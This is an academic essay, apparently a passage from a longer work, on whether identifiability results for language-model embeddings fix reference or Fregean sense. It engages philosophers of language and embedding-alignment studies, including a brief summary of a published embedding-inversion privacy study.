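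However, the tokens give us no reason to prefer gender over "gender XOR number". The direction (1, 1, 0) raises "elle" and "ils" by 1 and leaves "elles" unchanged, so the artificial variable has as definite a list of promoted tokens as gender does. We can tell the two directions apart by their lists, but we need to know some French to label one of them "gender".

### Renumbering the tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokeniser replaces each token with a number. The model receives only these numbers, not strings such as "cat", and each number corresponds to a row in the model's tables of vectors. Suppose "cat" is number 5 and "cherry" is number 8. We choose a permutation σ of all the numbers, apply it throughout the training corpus, change the vocabulary list to match, and train a new model.

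For any model (f, g) of the old corpus, we can define a model of the new one by

f′(σ(x)) = f(x) and g′(σ(y)) = g(y),

where σ(x) is the text x with every number replaced. The scores are the same as before, so p′(σ(y) | σ(x)) = p(y | x), and the new model fits the new corpus exactly as well as the old model fits the old one. The best models of the two corpora therefore correspond one to one. If they satisfy the diversity condition and the best distribution is unique, then perfect training on the new corpus gives the old vectors multiplied by a matrix. The result is the same equivalence class with other numbers attached.

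Real training should behave in much the same way. The numbers only select rows, and the rows usually start as random draws from a single distribution, so no number is special initially. If we also permuted the starting rows and kept the texts in the same order, the two runs should differ only by rounding error.

Suppose we renumber the corpus with a σ that exchanges only 5 and 8, but leave the vocabulary list unchanged. Anyone who decodes the new corpus with the old list will read "cherry" wherever the original had "cat", and "cat" wherever it had "cherry". The trained network is again the old one with two numbers exchanged. A direction that used to promote "cat", "kitten" and "purr" now promotes "cherry", "kitten" and "purr", although the only change is the number of one of the rows it promotes.

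The list that pairs token numbers with strings lies outside the network. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a related point in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. A transformer operates on vectors that encode sequences of token numbers, and people have trained the same architecture on images, brain scans and proteins. They conclude that it cannot encode that its vectors represent language rather than, say, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. This claim may be too strong if the statistics of English are distinctive enough to identify it, but that is a question about structure, and either way nobody could learn from the statistics that the string for number 5 is "cat".

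A fixed vocabulary fixes labels only relative to that vocabulary. We can establish that a direction promotes token 5, but we take for granted that token 5 is "cat" and that "cat" means something. Sharing a vocabulary prevents us from swapping the tokens "cat" and "cherry", but it doesn't block Putnam's permutation argument, which keeps the tokens in place and swaps the things they refer to.

### Vocabularies that overlap only in part

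Different developers usually build different vocabularies, and the theorems don't cover models whose vocabularies differ. Marconato and colleagues only conjecture that their equivalence holds for the tokens two such models share, "under suitable conditions on the next-token probabilities", and they don't specify those conditions.

The proof of the linear theorem uses only a pivot and d other tokens, so it can be applied to two models of dimension d that share d + 1 tokens. Suppose the ratios of these tokens' probabilities agree between the models after every text that both accept as input. If the pivot differences of the shared tokens span the space, the same steps as before give f(x) = M f′(x) for those texts.

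But the ratios may differ even when the models assign the same probabilities to the text. Baggio and Murphy note in *On the referential capacity of language models* that the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". Another tokeniser might keep the word whole. Suppose two models, one with each tokeniser, both correctly assign the next word after some text a probability of 0.06 for "silence", 0.02 for "motion" and 0.01 for "motionlessness". In the model that keeps the word whole, the token "motion" is a third as likely as "silence". In the model that splits it, "motion" also begins "motionlessness", so its probability is 0.03, half that of "silence". The two ratios would be almost equal after a passage from a physics textbook, where "motionlessness" hardly ever occurs. Because the discrepancy varies with the text, no constant correction can remove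 it.

Two models' vocabularies anchor the labels less when they share fewer tokens. A model trained on English and one trained on Russian might share little more than digits and punctuation. The theorem does not pair "cat" with "кошка", so that pairing would have to come from an outside source such as a dictionary.

### Reference through a word's history

Taking the meaning of "cat" for granted may be harmless if tokens get their meanings from human use. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that tokens may get their meanings this way. They draw on externalism, the view of Kripke, Putnam and others that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

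Their main example is Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel was the one who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about the man fits Gödel. If ants crawling through sand happen to trace the same sentence, their pattern refers to nobody. Luke's word differs because its history leads back to Peano through other people's use of the name.

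A model trained on Luke's sentence seems closer to Luke than to the ants, because its training text has the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that models can't produce words that refer because they receive only strings of symbols. They leave open whether a model belongs to the speech community in the way reference requires, and whether belonging requires a minimal intention to use words as the community does.

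Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, so the example shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human and presumably has intentions, so the example doesn't settle the harder question of whether something without intentions can refer.

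Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to answer that question without attributing mental states to models. Kripke held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, I have not passed on the old name. Koch argues that the intention matters only because it secures continuity between earlier and later uses. Once a speaker has picked up a name, it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. Training secures this continuity in a language model by making the model use names as its training texts do. Koch extends the argument from names to some general terms.

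Both papers concern the words in a model's output, and neither claims that the model's internal vectors refer. Mandelkern and Linzen mention these vectors only when they discuss ambiguity. If a model produces "Kim won't eat the kiwi", we might want to know whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. They cite a finding that in BERT, an earlier language model, the vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. The vectors here are evidence about which word the model has produced.

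If reference depends on history, the equivalence class can't determine what words refer to, even output words. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. Suppose the trails happened to match Wikipedia token for token. A model trained on the trails and a model trained on Wikipedia could then make the same predictions and belong to the same class, but only in the second model's training text would the word "Peano" be historically connected to the person Peano.

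### What history leaves out

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues that a word's history alone doesn't explain its reference. People acquired the word "water" through encounters with H₂O, but each encounter was also with oxygen. The word's history connects it to both, so it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. This resembles Quine's problem, since oxygen is present wherever water is, just as rabbit parts are present wherever rabbits are.

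Chemists use "water" loosely when they ask for a warm water bath, and more strictly in experiments that are sensitive to isotopes. So deferring to chemists could make ordinary speakers' word "water" refer only to pure H₂O if speakers deferred to the right subset of the chemists' uses. It is hard to see how the history of the word alone selects that subset.

This is a problem for any theory that explains reference by history alone, not just for its application to language models. People's word "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, so something besides history must help determine what it refers to. A defender of inherited reference can say that people had already supplied this extra ingredient before anyone trained a model, and that the model only has to pass on a word that already refers. The remaining question is what passing on a word requires. Ostertag doubts that models have the intentions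 Kripke asked for, but accepts that if they do, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other speakers, nothing in principle prevents a model's words from referring.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions are necessary for meaning and that models lack them. Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and assumes she means the sports equipment. Most people would still judge what she said to be false, so her intention seems to settle which word she used. An intention can also settle which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain.

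These intentions needn't be conscious. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is enough that a speaker has concepts that correspond to her words and explain what she says. They deny that models have even this much, partly because "bat" receives the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The vector a model looks up for a token is indeed fixed, but the vectors it computes afterwards depend on the surrounding text, as the clusters in BERT show. A model can therefore respond differently to the two words. The part of their argument that remains is that a set of vectors, however well sorted, has many possible interpretations. Their thesis is about outputs, but this part applies to internal directions too.

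Hattiangadi and Schoubye also allow an exception. Suppose Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. If she later reports the remark, her word "bat" means whatever the speaker's did. They consider this use of an ambiguous word rare among people, but it might be the normal case for a model that has learned all its words from other people's text. That assumes a model can defer to anyone at all, and they hold, following Kripke, that deferring requires an intention.

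### Which words, and which language

Even if some output words inherit reference, many may not. Baggio and Murphy point out that the externalists' examples are nearly all names and terms for natural kinds. It is unclear what the history of "democracy" or "mathematics" leads back to, and "here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom they have in mind. Baggio and Murphy first accept the externalists' argument for the narrow class of words it fits, but later say that words never refer and that only people do, by using words. These two positions seem hard to reconcile. As a compromise, they suggest that a model's text can be about electrons without referring to them. This may be enough for checking a model's summary of a physics paper, because we can ask whether its claims about electrons are correct.

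Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch that names in a model's output refer, but rejects the argument from causal history. Koch says that models apply words just as their training texts do. Green replies that some of those texts record people looking at a red beach ball and calling it red, or apologising to one another, and a model may be able to do neither. Green's alternative relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is roughly uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. Someone who knows that "Mbwa anabweka" is a Swahili sentence, and which part is the verb, can utter it without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Since models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings too, including words such as "every" and "not", which no one introduced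 by pointing at something.

The corpus with the exchanged nouns is a problem for both accounts. A model trained on it will produce "Cherries purr", which is grammatical English. On Green's account, the sentence seems to be about cherries and false, but the corpus has "cherry" exactly where people had written "cat", so the word's history leads back to cats. On Koch's account, the sentence could be true, like a sentence in a simple code. We can't choose between the accounts by inspecting the network, because it has the same vectors as a network trained on ordinary English. We would have to decide whether someone who replaces words throughout a text has written false English or true code, and that depends on people's conventions.

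### Three labelling questions

A direction that promotes "queen" need not refer to anything, even if Koch or Green is right that "queen" in a model's output refers to queens. Koch's argument requires an earlier use that training can continue, and nobody used the direction before the model existed. Green's argument requires an utterance, and a model outputs tokens, not directions. A list of promoted tokens can also mislead about what a direction responds to. A direction that promotes "umbrella" might respond to rain in a story or to lists of things people leave on trains.

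Labelling a direction by way of the vocabulary therefore involves three separate questions, which the token "chat" can illustrate.

- From direction to token: does the direction raise the score of "chat"? The probabilities answer this, and the answer is the same in every equivalent model with the same vocabulary.
- From token to word: is this the English word for a conversation or the French word for a cat? That depends on the surrounding text and on the conventions of English and French speakers. Some tokens, such as "lessness", are not words in either language.
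- From word to world: does the French word refer to cats, and if so, why? Externalists appeal to the word's history, their critics to speakers' intentions, and the predictions are compatible with both.

The theorems apply only to the step from a direction to the tokens it promotes. Someone who names a direction "gender" because it promotes "queen", "actress" and "elle" gets those tokens from the model but relies on their own knowledge of English and French to connect them to gender.

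## Whether what is recovered is only structure

If we set aside what we know about the tokens' meanings, a model's vectors give us only a pattern of relations. In the Paris-and-Rome models, for instance, the city text's embedding is the sum of two others. Three baskets fit the same description if one holds an apple, another a pear, and the third both. On the structuralist reading, identifiability theorems recover only such patterns, and nothing about the things related. Philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether a pattern alone is worth knowing.

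### Newman's objection to Russell

According to Demopoulos and Friedman, the central claim of Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) is that our knowledge of the external world is purely structural. Russell thought that we perceive only the effects physical things have on us. If different effects have different causes, we can infer that the causes form a pattern like that of our perceptions, even though we don't know what the causes are.

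The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge is almost empty. Suppose all we know about three unseen things is that some relation arranges them in a chain, holding only from the first to the second and from the second to the third. A teaspoon, the Moon and a bus fit this description, because we can define a relation that holds only from the teaspoon to the Moon and from the Moon to the bus. This relation is peculiar, but it exists. Any three things can be chained this way, in six different orders, so the claim that some relation arranges them in a chain tells us only that there are three of them.

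The same argument works for structures of any size. We take as many things as the structure has points, pair each thing with a different point, and define a relation that holds between two things whenever the original relation holds between their points.

In *Is Structure Not Enough*, Votsis presents Newman's objection as a dilemma: Russell's view is either trivial or false. It is trivial if we know only that some relation with the right structure exists, and false if we know anything more about the relation, because then our knowledge isn't purely structural. Philosophers mostly ignored Newman's paper until 1985, when Demopoulos and Friedman used it against a more recent way of stating a theory's structural content.

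A theory's Ramsey sentence replaces its terms for unobservable things with "something". Suppose a theory says that every magnet contains a magnetic fluid, and that whatever contains this fluid attracts iron. Its Ramsey sentence is "There is some property that every magnet has, and whatever has it attracts iron." If magnets attract iron, this sentence is true whether or not there is a fluid, because the property could simply be attracting iron, so the sentence adds nothing to the observation. *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013) quotes Demopoulos and Friedman's general claim that if a theory is consistent and its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is true too, provided the world contains the right number of things.

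The usual reply is that Russell should have meant natural relations, not arbitrary lists of pairs. Lewis's eligibility is one way to draw this distinction. Newman expected this kind of reply. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* recounts that he thought a defender who began by separating real relations from fictitious ones would end up having to separate "important" from "trivial" ones, which is much harder to defend.

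It is safer to specify the relation in advance. If we learn that the relation "is a parent of" arranges three people in a chain, we know that one of them is a grandparent of another, even if we can't tell who is who. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell along similar lines. On the first, we know only that some relations make a theory true, which is little more than knowing how many things there are. On the second, we know a particular structure up to isomorphism, meaning up to a one-to-one exchange of the things in it. We then know how the things are related without knowing which things they are, and Lutz considers this far from trivial.

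### How much structure the equivalence class fixes

A shared linear structure is trivial when there are few enough texts. Suppose two models have d-dimensional embeddings, and each model's embeddings of the same d or fewer texts are linearly independent. Then some invertible matrix maps one model's embeddings of those texts exactly onto the other's, however different the models' predictions are.

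With more texts, the matrix soon runs out of freedom. The embeddings of n texts have dn coordinates in all, and the matrix has d² entries. We can use those entries to put the first d embeddings wherever we like. Every other embedding then has d weights relative to the first d, and no permitted change can alter them. The class therefore fixes

dn − d² = d(n − d)

numbers. In the Paris-and-Rome models, d is 2 and n is 3, and the two fixed numbers are the city text's weights, 1 and 1. With 4,096 dimensions, as in LLaMA-2, and 100,000 texts, the class fixes about 393 million numbers, which is 96 percent of the number of coordinates. (If free output biases allow a shift as well, the count is d(n − d − 1), only 4,096 lower.) Two unrelated models would have practically no chance of agreeing on so many.

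Newman's objection applies to complicated structures as well as simple ones, so a large count doesn't by itself answer it. We could write each of the 100,000 embeddings on its own pebble, and call one pebble the "sum" of two others when its numbers are the sums of theirs. The pebbles would then have the same linear structure as the texts. So it is trivial to say that some way of adding pebbles, or texts, produces this structure.

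The theorems avoid this problem because they specify the relation. The class contains the same information as the next-token probabilities, so if we say the city text's embedding is the sum of the French and Italian ones, we are making a claim about the model's log-ratios. Anyone who can see the model's output can check this claim, and it could have been false. If the model also predicts well, these ratios approximate how people continue such texts, so we also learn something about text from the structure.

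### From text to the world

A structuralist might go further and argue that text has this structure because of the world, so the embeddings reveal the structure of the world too. But if this means only that some things outside the text have some relations that match the embeddings, Newman's objection applies again, because the pebbles also have such relations. To make an informative claim, we have to say which things correspond to which vectors, and which relation among those things we mean.

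Researchers usually say which vector belongs to which thing and what they are measuring. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a study in which Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the GPS coordinates of cities and countries from language models' vectors, and did better than chance with every model. This is a finding about the models because the researchers had decided beforehand which vector belonged to which place and what they would measure. If we remove the place names and the word "coordinates", we are left with a pattern that a set of pebbles could also have.

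In another study that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of text characters, with examples of which position counted as "left" or "north". The model could then apply related words to new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the whole scheme. What it had learned from text about direction words apparently fitted the rotated grids too, and the examples in the prompt determined which orientation to use.

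Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a structural match isn't enough to make a representation refer to anything, partly because such matches are trivial to find. They think structure can contribute to reference if the representation also has suitable causal and historical relations to what it represents. They allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

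### Matching two spaces without labels

Researchers have used the structure of two representations to match them without being told which vectors correspond. Nobody could do this if that structure were as empty as Newman's chain.

Word embeddings give each word in a language a vector based on how people use it in text. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues used a small dictionary to learn a linear map from one language's vectors to another's. Later methods needed only a few dozen known pairs, such as numerals or loan words, and then none. In one approach that needs no known pairs, one network translates vectors from the first language to the second, while another learns to distinguish the translated vectors from genuine ones. Training continues until the other network can no longer tell them apart. Researchers can then extract a bilingual dictionary by looking up each translated vector's neighbours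 in the second language.

Some of these results rely on more than geometry. Dar (2025) notes in *mini-vec2vec* that methods for matching words across languages often exploit words common to both languages, or differences in word frequency. A word spelled the same in both languages effectively gives the method a labeled pair.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed such clues. They worked with text encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector, and called their method vec2vec. For each pair of encoders, they collected a million passages for one and a million different passages for the other, all from a dataset of questions and Wikipedia answers. They trained a network to translate between the two spaces through a shared one. Besides making translated vectors hard to distinguish from genuine ones, the training encouraged two things:

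- Translating a vector to the other space and back should return the original vector.
- The dot product of any two vectors should stay the same after translation.

To test the result, they gave new passages to both encoders, translated the first encoder's vectors, and checked whether the nearest of thousands of candidates came from the same passage. Three of the five main encoders build on BERT, an earlier model, and their vectors matched at least 99 percent of the time even without translation. The best evidence therefore comes from the 14 pairs of encoders with different origins, counting each direction separately, which matched about as often as random guesses without translation. The table's first three rows cover these pairs, and the last row covers translation to and from CLIP, an encoder that learned from images as well as text.

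| Test passages | Candidates | Correct matches with vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 8,192 | 82 to 100 percent |
| Tweets | 800 | 53 to 100 percent |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1 to 60 percent |
| Same dataset, one encoder is CLIP | 8,192 | 0 to 72 percent |

Jha and colleagues describe the accuracy on both tweets and medical records as high, but for most combinations of encoders, fewer than a third of the medical records were matched correctly. They also emphasise the cosine similarity between translated vectors and their targets, which is a poor guide to accuracy. For translation from Granite to GTE, the cosine averaged 0.87, but a baseline method reached 0.85 while almost never finding the right passage.

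Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs. Because their networks are nonlinear, the translation might have created some of the structure rather than recovered it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2026 overview, raises this concern about nonlinear methods in general and treats a successful linear map as stronger evidence.

Dar's method addresses both problems. It groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters, calculates the cosine between every two cluster centres within each encoder, and searches for the pairing of clusters across encoders that makes the two tables of cosines agree best. It repeats this 30 times, then uses the paired clusters as landmarks to roughly match individual vectors. Finally, it fits a rotation or reflection to the matched vectors and refines it in many small steps. On the same five encoders and 60,000 sentences, the method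 found the right sentence 96 to 100 percent of the time for all 20 combinations. One pair of encoders needed 30 clusters. When a run went wrong, accuracy fell only to about 90 percent.

There are more than 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways to pair 8,192 vectors with 8,192 others. If the only structure in each set were the number of vectors, every pairing would be equally good, and no method could do better than chance. These results therefore show that the encoders share a rich structure.

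But the methods of Dar et al. and Jha et al. compare dot products or cosines, which the linear theorem does not guarantee, because linear maps can change them. Suppose we subtract the mean embedding in each of the two Paris-and-Rome models. The cosine of −0.8 is then between the French and Italian texts in the first model, but between the French and city texts in the second. All other pairs have a cosine of −0.32. Matching the texts by their cosines therefore pairs the first model's city text with the second model's Italian text, which is wrong.

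Text encoders such as E5 and GTE can avoid this problem because their contrastive training shapes cosines directly. For next-token predictors, we could first whiten both sets of embeddings, which reduces the unknown linear map to a rotation or reflection if both sets come from similar texts. This doesn't help with only three texts in two dimensions. Whitening puts any three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle unless they lie on one line, so we would again know only how many points there are. With many more texts than dimensions, whitening preserves much of the structure.

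Even then, a method can't distinguish parts of the structure that a symmetry exchanges. In the first Paris-and-Rome model, swapping the two coordinates exchanges the French and Italian texts and leaves the pattern unchanged. Without looking at the tokens, we couldn't tell which texts were about France. Ordinary language presumably has few exact symmetries like this.

### What a match between representations shows

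If we have two maps of the same island with no names on them, we can match their coastlines to find which points correspond, but we still won't know which island it is. If one map has names, we can copy them onto the other.

Jha and colleagues applied their method to an imagined attack in which someone steals a database of vectors without the texts or the encoder that produced them. The attacker translates the vectors into the space of a known encoder, then uses existing tools to recover some of the text. Using a language model as the judge, they found that the recovered text revealed information about up to 80 percent of 50 emails from the energy company Enron, depending on the encoders. The attack works because the attacker can already read the texts they give to the known encoder. An attacker with two stolen databases and no readable text could match the vectors but not learn what any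 of them meant.

A match could still be indirect evidence about the world if the world best explained it. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, text and image models grow more similar as they improve because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* proves a version of this for idealised networks that learn from pairs of inputs, such as two views of one scene. Under some further conditions, separate networks learn the same representation up to a rotation if they receive renderings of one world and their pairs relate the same states of that world. But the theorem assumes a common world, so it can't show that a match between two given models comes from one. Two text encoders might match because they learned from similar text in similar ways.

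Images and text have less in common, so a match between them would be stronger evidence. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that agreement between image models and text models is still far lower than between models of the same kind. They add that model depth and width can distort common similarity measures. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) describes a method for matching images with text without any image–text pairs, but the method uses known correspondences among several image encoders and among several text encoders.

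Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that the agreement comes from relations between objects and their attributes, which different models encode linearly. They found that the vectors of common words agree better across models than those of rare words, as we would expect if a lack of data makes representations noisier. This is a plausible account of how the world could shape both kinds of model, but it relies on knowing what the objects and attributes are, which we can't learn from the agreement alone.

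### Does matching support reference?

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks label-free matching does support reference. Søgaard argues that if language models had learned only syntax and the inferential relations between expressions, nobody could use their representations to extract a bilingual dictionary without supervision. People have done this, so Søgaard concludes that the models must have learned something more. Søgaard calls it weak referential semantics because it relates words to representations of the world, such as images or recordings of brain activity, instead of to the world itself.

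The first step of this argument is doubtful. The German "Hund" is related to "Tier" and "bellen" much as "dog" is related to "animal" and "bark". Two systems that had learned only these relations could use them to match "Hund" with "dog", so an inferential theory predicts that such dictionaries are possible. Matching a word with photographs of dogs links it better to dogs, but only because light from real dogs reached a camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that connecting vectors to other vectors leaves open how any of them come to be about anything.

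Søgaard rejects Newman's objection in a footnote, arguing that matches between a model's representations and what they refer to aren't trivial when the metric, cosine distance, is fixed. A next-token predictor's output doesn't fix that metric, but Søgaard doesn't need it, because the linear structure of many texts is already far from trivial. The objection still applies to the step from representations to the world, because fixing a metric on the vectors doesn't determine which things or relations the vectors should match.

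According to the footnote, real models match the world at best homomorphically, so several things may correspond to one representation. This strengthens the objection because it makes matches easier to find. Finally, Søgaard says the objection doesn't apply to world models because their relations are interpretable by definition. Specifying the relations does avoid triviality, but people then supply the interpretation that the structure lacks.

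A better argument in the same paper is about how a system uses a structural match. In Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, such a match can give a system's states content if it directly explains how the system succeeds at its task. Søgaard cites evidence that models do better on various tasks when their structure is closer to that of knowledge bases or of models for other languages. This evidence concerns what the system does with the match, not just whether the match exists. Frances Egan objects that whether an explanation counts as direct depends on what investigators find simplest, which is an odd thing for content to depend on. The argument also faces a difficulty specific to next-token predictors, which are trained to predict text. A match with patterns in text seems to explain their success at least as directly as a match with things in the world.

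Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training can give a language model a function that involves the world. When people rate a model's answers for truthfulness and developers train it on those ratings, success depends on how the world is and not just on which token comes next. In their view, the model's representations can then be wrong about the world as well as about text.

Søgaard objects that a model might already be so good that this training changes none of its weights. The two models would then be identical, and it seems absurd that only one of them could refer to things. Someone who thinks that reference depends on history can accept that only one does, as they would for the models trained on Wikipedia and on matching ant trails. A perfect forgery of a banknote is likewise physically identical to a real one, and is worthless only because of its history.

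## Whether what is recovered is Fregean sense

Relations among vectors may not determine what words refer to, but meaning may involve more than reference. Gottlob Frege held that a name presents its reference in a particular way, which he called its sense. Some writers think that language models' vectors capture something like this, so a model could have sense without reference.

### Frege's four tasks

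Frege's "On Sense and Reference" (1892) starts from a puzzle about identity. Ancient observers called the bright light in the evening sky Hesperus and the one in the morning sky Phosphorus, and both are the planet Venus. (Frege wrote of "the evening star" and "the morning star".) "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, whereas "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery. If names contributed only their reference, the two sentences would have the same content, and neither would be informative.

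*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) recounts Frege's comparison of sense to the image inside a telescope. The moon is the reference, the image in the telescope is the sense, and the image on each observer's retina is a private conception. The image in the telescope shows the moon from only one side, but many people can look at the same image.

Frege's theory gives sense four tasks:

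- Difference: the two names have different senses, which is why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can inform someone who understands both.
- Reference: sense determines reference, so two names with the same sense can't refer to different things.
- Composition: the sense of a whole expression depends on its structure and the senses of its parts, as *Frege on the reference of sentences* (2024) explains. Frege calls the sense of a sentence a thought.
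- Sharing: everyone who knows the language can grasp the sense of a name. *Frege's theory of sense* adds that, for Frege, we can understand a name without knowing its reference.

If the equivalence class of a language model recovers sense, it should be able to perform these tasks.

### Difference: too fine and too coarse

Marconato and colleagues proved that only the ℳ-part of an embedding affects predictions, so if two texts have the same ℳ-part, the model gives the same next-token probabilities after both. The converse also holds. Suppose the probabilities after two texts are equal, and let v be the difference between their ℳ-parts. Then v has a dot product of zero with every vector in G, the space that the pivot differences span. Since v lies in ℳ, it is the projection onto F of some vector u in G. Since v also lies in F, v · v = v · u = 0, so v is zero and the two ℳ-parts are the same.

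Whether two texts have the same ℳ-part is therefore an invariant, and it distinguishes "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus". A good model gives "evening" a higher probability after "The Greeks looked for Hesperus in the" than after the same text with "Phosphorus" instead, so the two texts have different embeddings in every equivalent model.

"Colour" and "color" are another example of words with the same sense but different vectors. Their vectors differ in a model that keeps to one spelling convention, which favours "centre" after "The colour scheme of the shopping" and "center" after the American version. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (2023) investigates how far models keep to one convention. Someone who understands both spellings learns nothing about colours from the sentence "Colour is color", so the spellings have the same sense in Frege's theory.

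The size of a difference doesn't reliably show whether it is one of sense or only of spelling. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* cites a finding that word vectors for British and American variants have relatively high cosine similarity, but linear maps can change cosines. Measuring the distance between predictions doesn't help either. Suppose "evening" has a probability of 0.8 and "morning" 0.2 after the Hesperus text, and the reverse after the Phosphorus text. If "centre" has a probability of 0.8 and "center" 0.2 after the British text, and the reverse after the American text, the Fisher–Rao distance between the two predictions is about 1.29 in both cases.

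The vectors can also be too coarse. "2 + 2" and "8 − 4" present the number four in different ways, so they differ in sense. But a model could give exactly the same next-token probabilities after "2 + 2 =" and "8 − 4 =", and the two texts would then have the same ℳ-part.

We could instead require two texts to lead to the same predictions whatever text we add to them. That separates the two sums, because the model will predict different numbers if we add "4. The first number was". But it also separates every text from every other, since we can add "Copy out the text above:", so each string would have its own sense. *A Type Theory of Sense* (Poernomo, 2026) describes a similar dilemma for older theories. Theories that define content by possible worlds give logically equivalent expressions the same content, while theories that define it by syntax draw too many distinctions.

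### Reference

The class does not determine reference if a permuted interpretation fits the predictions equally well. Putnam's Twin Earth example leads to the same conclusion without a permuted interpretation. Suppose a distant planet is just like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, the two populations could have written the same texts, token for token. Models trained on those texts could make the same predictions and belong to the same class. Yet Putnam holds that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet.

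If he is right, and the models' words refer to whatever the writers' words did, the class can't be a sense that determines reference. An internalist could reject his verdict, and Baggio and Murphy point to several critiques of it, but the class would still need some way to get from a word to an object. Schüle quotes Michael Dummett's description of sense as "some means by which a reference is determined", whereas a model uses an embedding to get from a text to the next token.

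### Composition

Relational linearity, the equation f(sq) = A f(s) + a for a text s and a query q, supplies part of what Frege wanted. The query acts like a predicate, which for Frege is a function that takes what a name contributes and gives a result. The functions also combine. If a model represents two queries linearly on the whole embedding space, adding both gives

f(sq₁q₂) = A₂A₁f(s) + A₂a₁ + a₂,

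so the matrix for the pair is the product of the two matrices.

But composition has to work for every expression, and some queries don't satisfy the equation. If senses compose, replacing a part with another that has the same sense preserves the sense of the whole. Suppose "2 + 2 =" and "8 − 4 =" have identical embeddings. Adding "4. The first number was" to both produces texts with different embeddings, so the new embedding is not a function of the old one, linear or otherwise. The model can still answer correctly because it computes the new embedding from the whole text, including the earlier numbers.

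Relational linearity also divides a text only into a beginning and an ending, while Frege's composition follows grammar. In "The man who saw Hesperus left", the last two words are not a grammatical unit, although they could be the ending when the beginning is "The man who saw". To recover the structure of the thought, we would need to know that "left" goes with "the man".

### Sharing

Two models with the same predictions share an equivalence class, which gives a precise version of what Schüle calls the objectivity of these representations. Schüle claims more broadly that models trained by similar methods on similar data will have similar representations. But the linear theorem requires equal predictions, and a change of corpus can alter the predictions after every text. If we add many chemistry textbooks to a corpus, the model will predict "atoms" after "phosphorus" more often, and its predictions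 everywhere else may change by smaller amounts, because it has to divide its probabilities among a different mixture of texts. There may then be no single matrix that relates the old embeddings to the new ones.

Frege accepted that in everyday language the sense of a name can vary among speakers, as long as the reference stays the same. In a footnote, he imagines one person who takes the sense of "Aristotle" to be "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great", and another who takes it to be "the teacher of Alexander the Great who was born in Stagira". The equivalence class doesn't determine reference, so it can't guarantee that the reference stays the same.

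### Which vector would have the sense?

Frege assigns senses to names, predicates and sentences. In a next-token predictor, f maps a whole context to a vector and g maps a token to a vector, and neither the context nor the token is a word in a sentence.

In "They met by the bank and swam", the embedding at "bank" depends only on "They met by the bank". It would be the same if the sentence continued "and asked for a loan". Frege wrote in 1884 that we should ask for a word's meaning only in the context of a sentence, but this embedding reflects only part of the sentence. The model also uses it to predict the next word, which is different from representing "bank" itself.

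The unembeddings have the opposite problem, because they do not depend on context. The token "bank" has one vector for both meanings, and "Hesperus" may have no vector if the tokeniser splits it. An argument like the one for ℳ shows that two tokens have the same 𝒩-part exactly when they are equally likely after every text. Hardly any synonyms could meet that condition.

Even for a complete sentence, the embedding after the full stop need not represent the thought the sentence expresses, because it only has to contain what helps to predict how the next sentence begins. Questions, commands and fragments such as "The capital of France is" also have embeddings, although a fragment expresses no complete thought.

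The best candidates for a word's sense are the vectors that a model's earlier layers compute for individual words, which vary with the surrounding text. In BERT, which reads text in both directions, such a vector can depend on the whole sentence. But the exact linear theorem doesn't cover these vectors.

### Three attempts to find sense in language models

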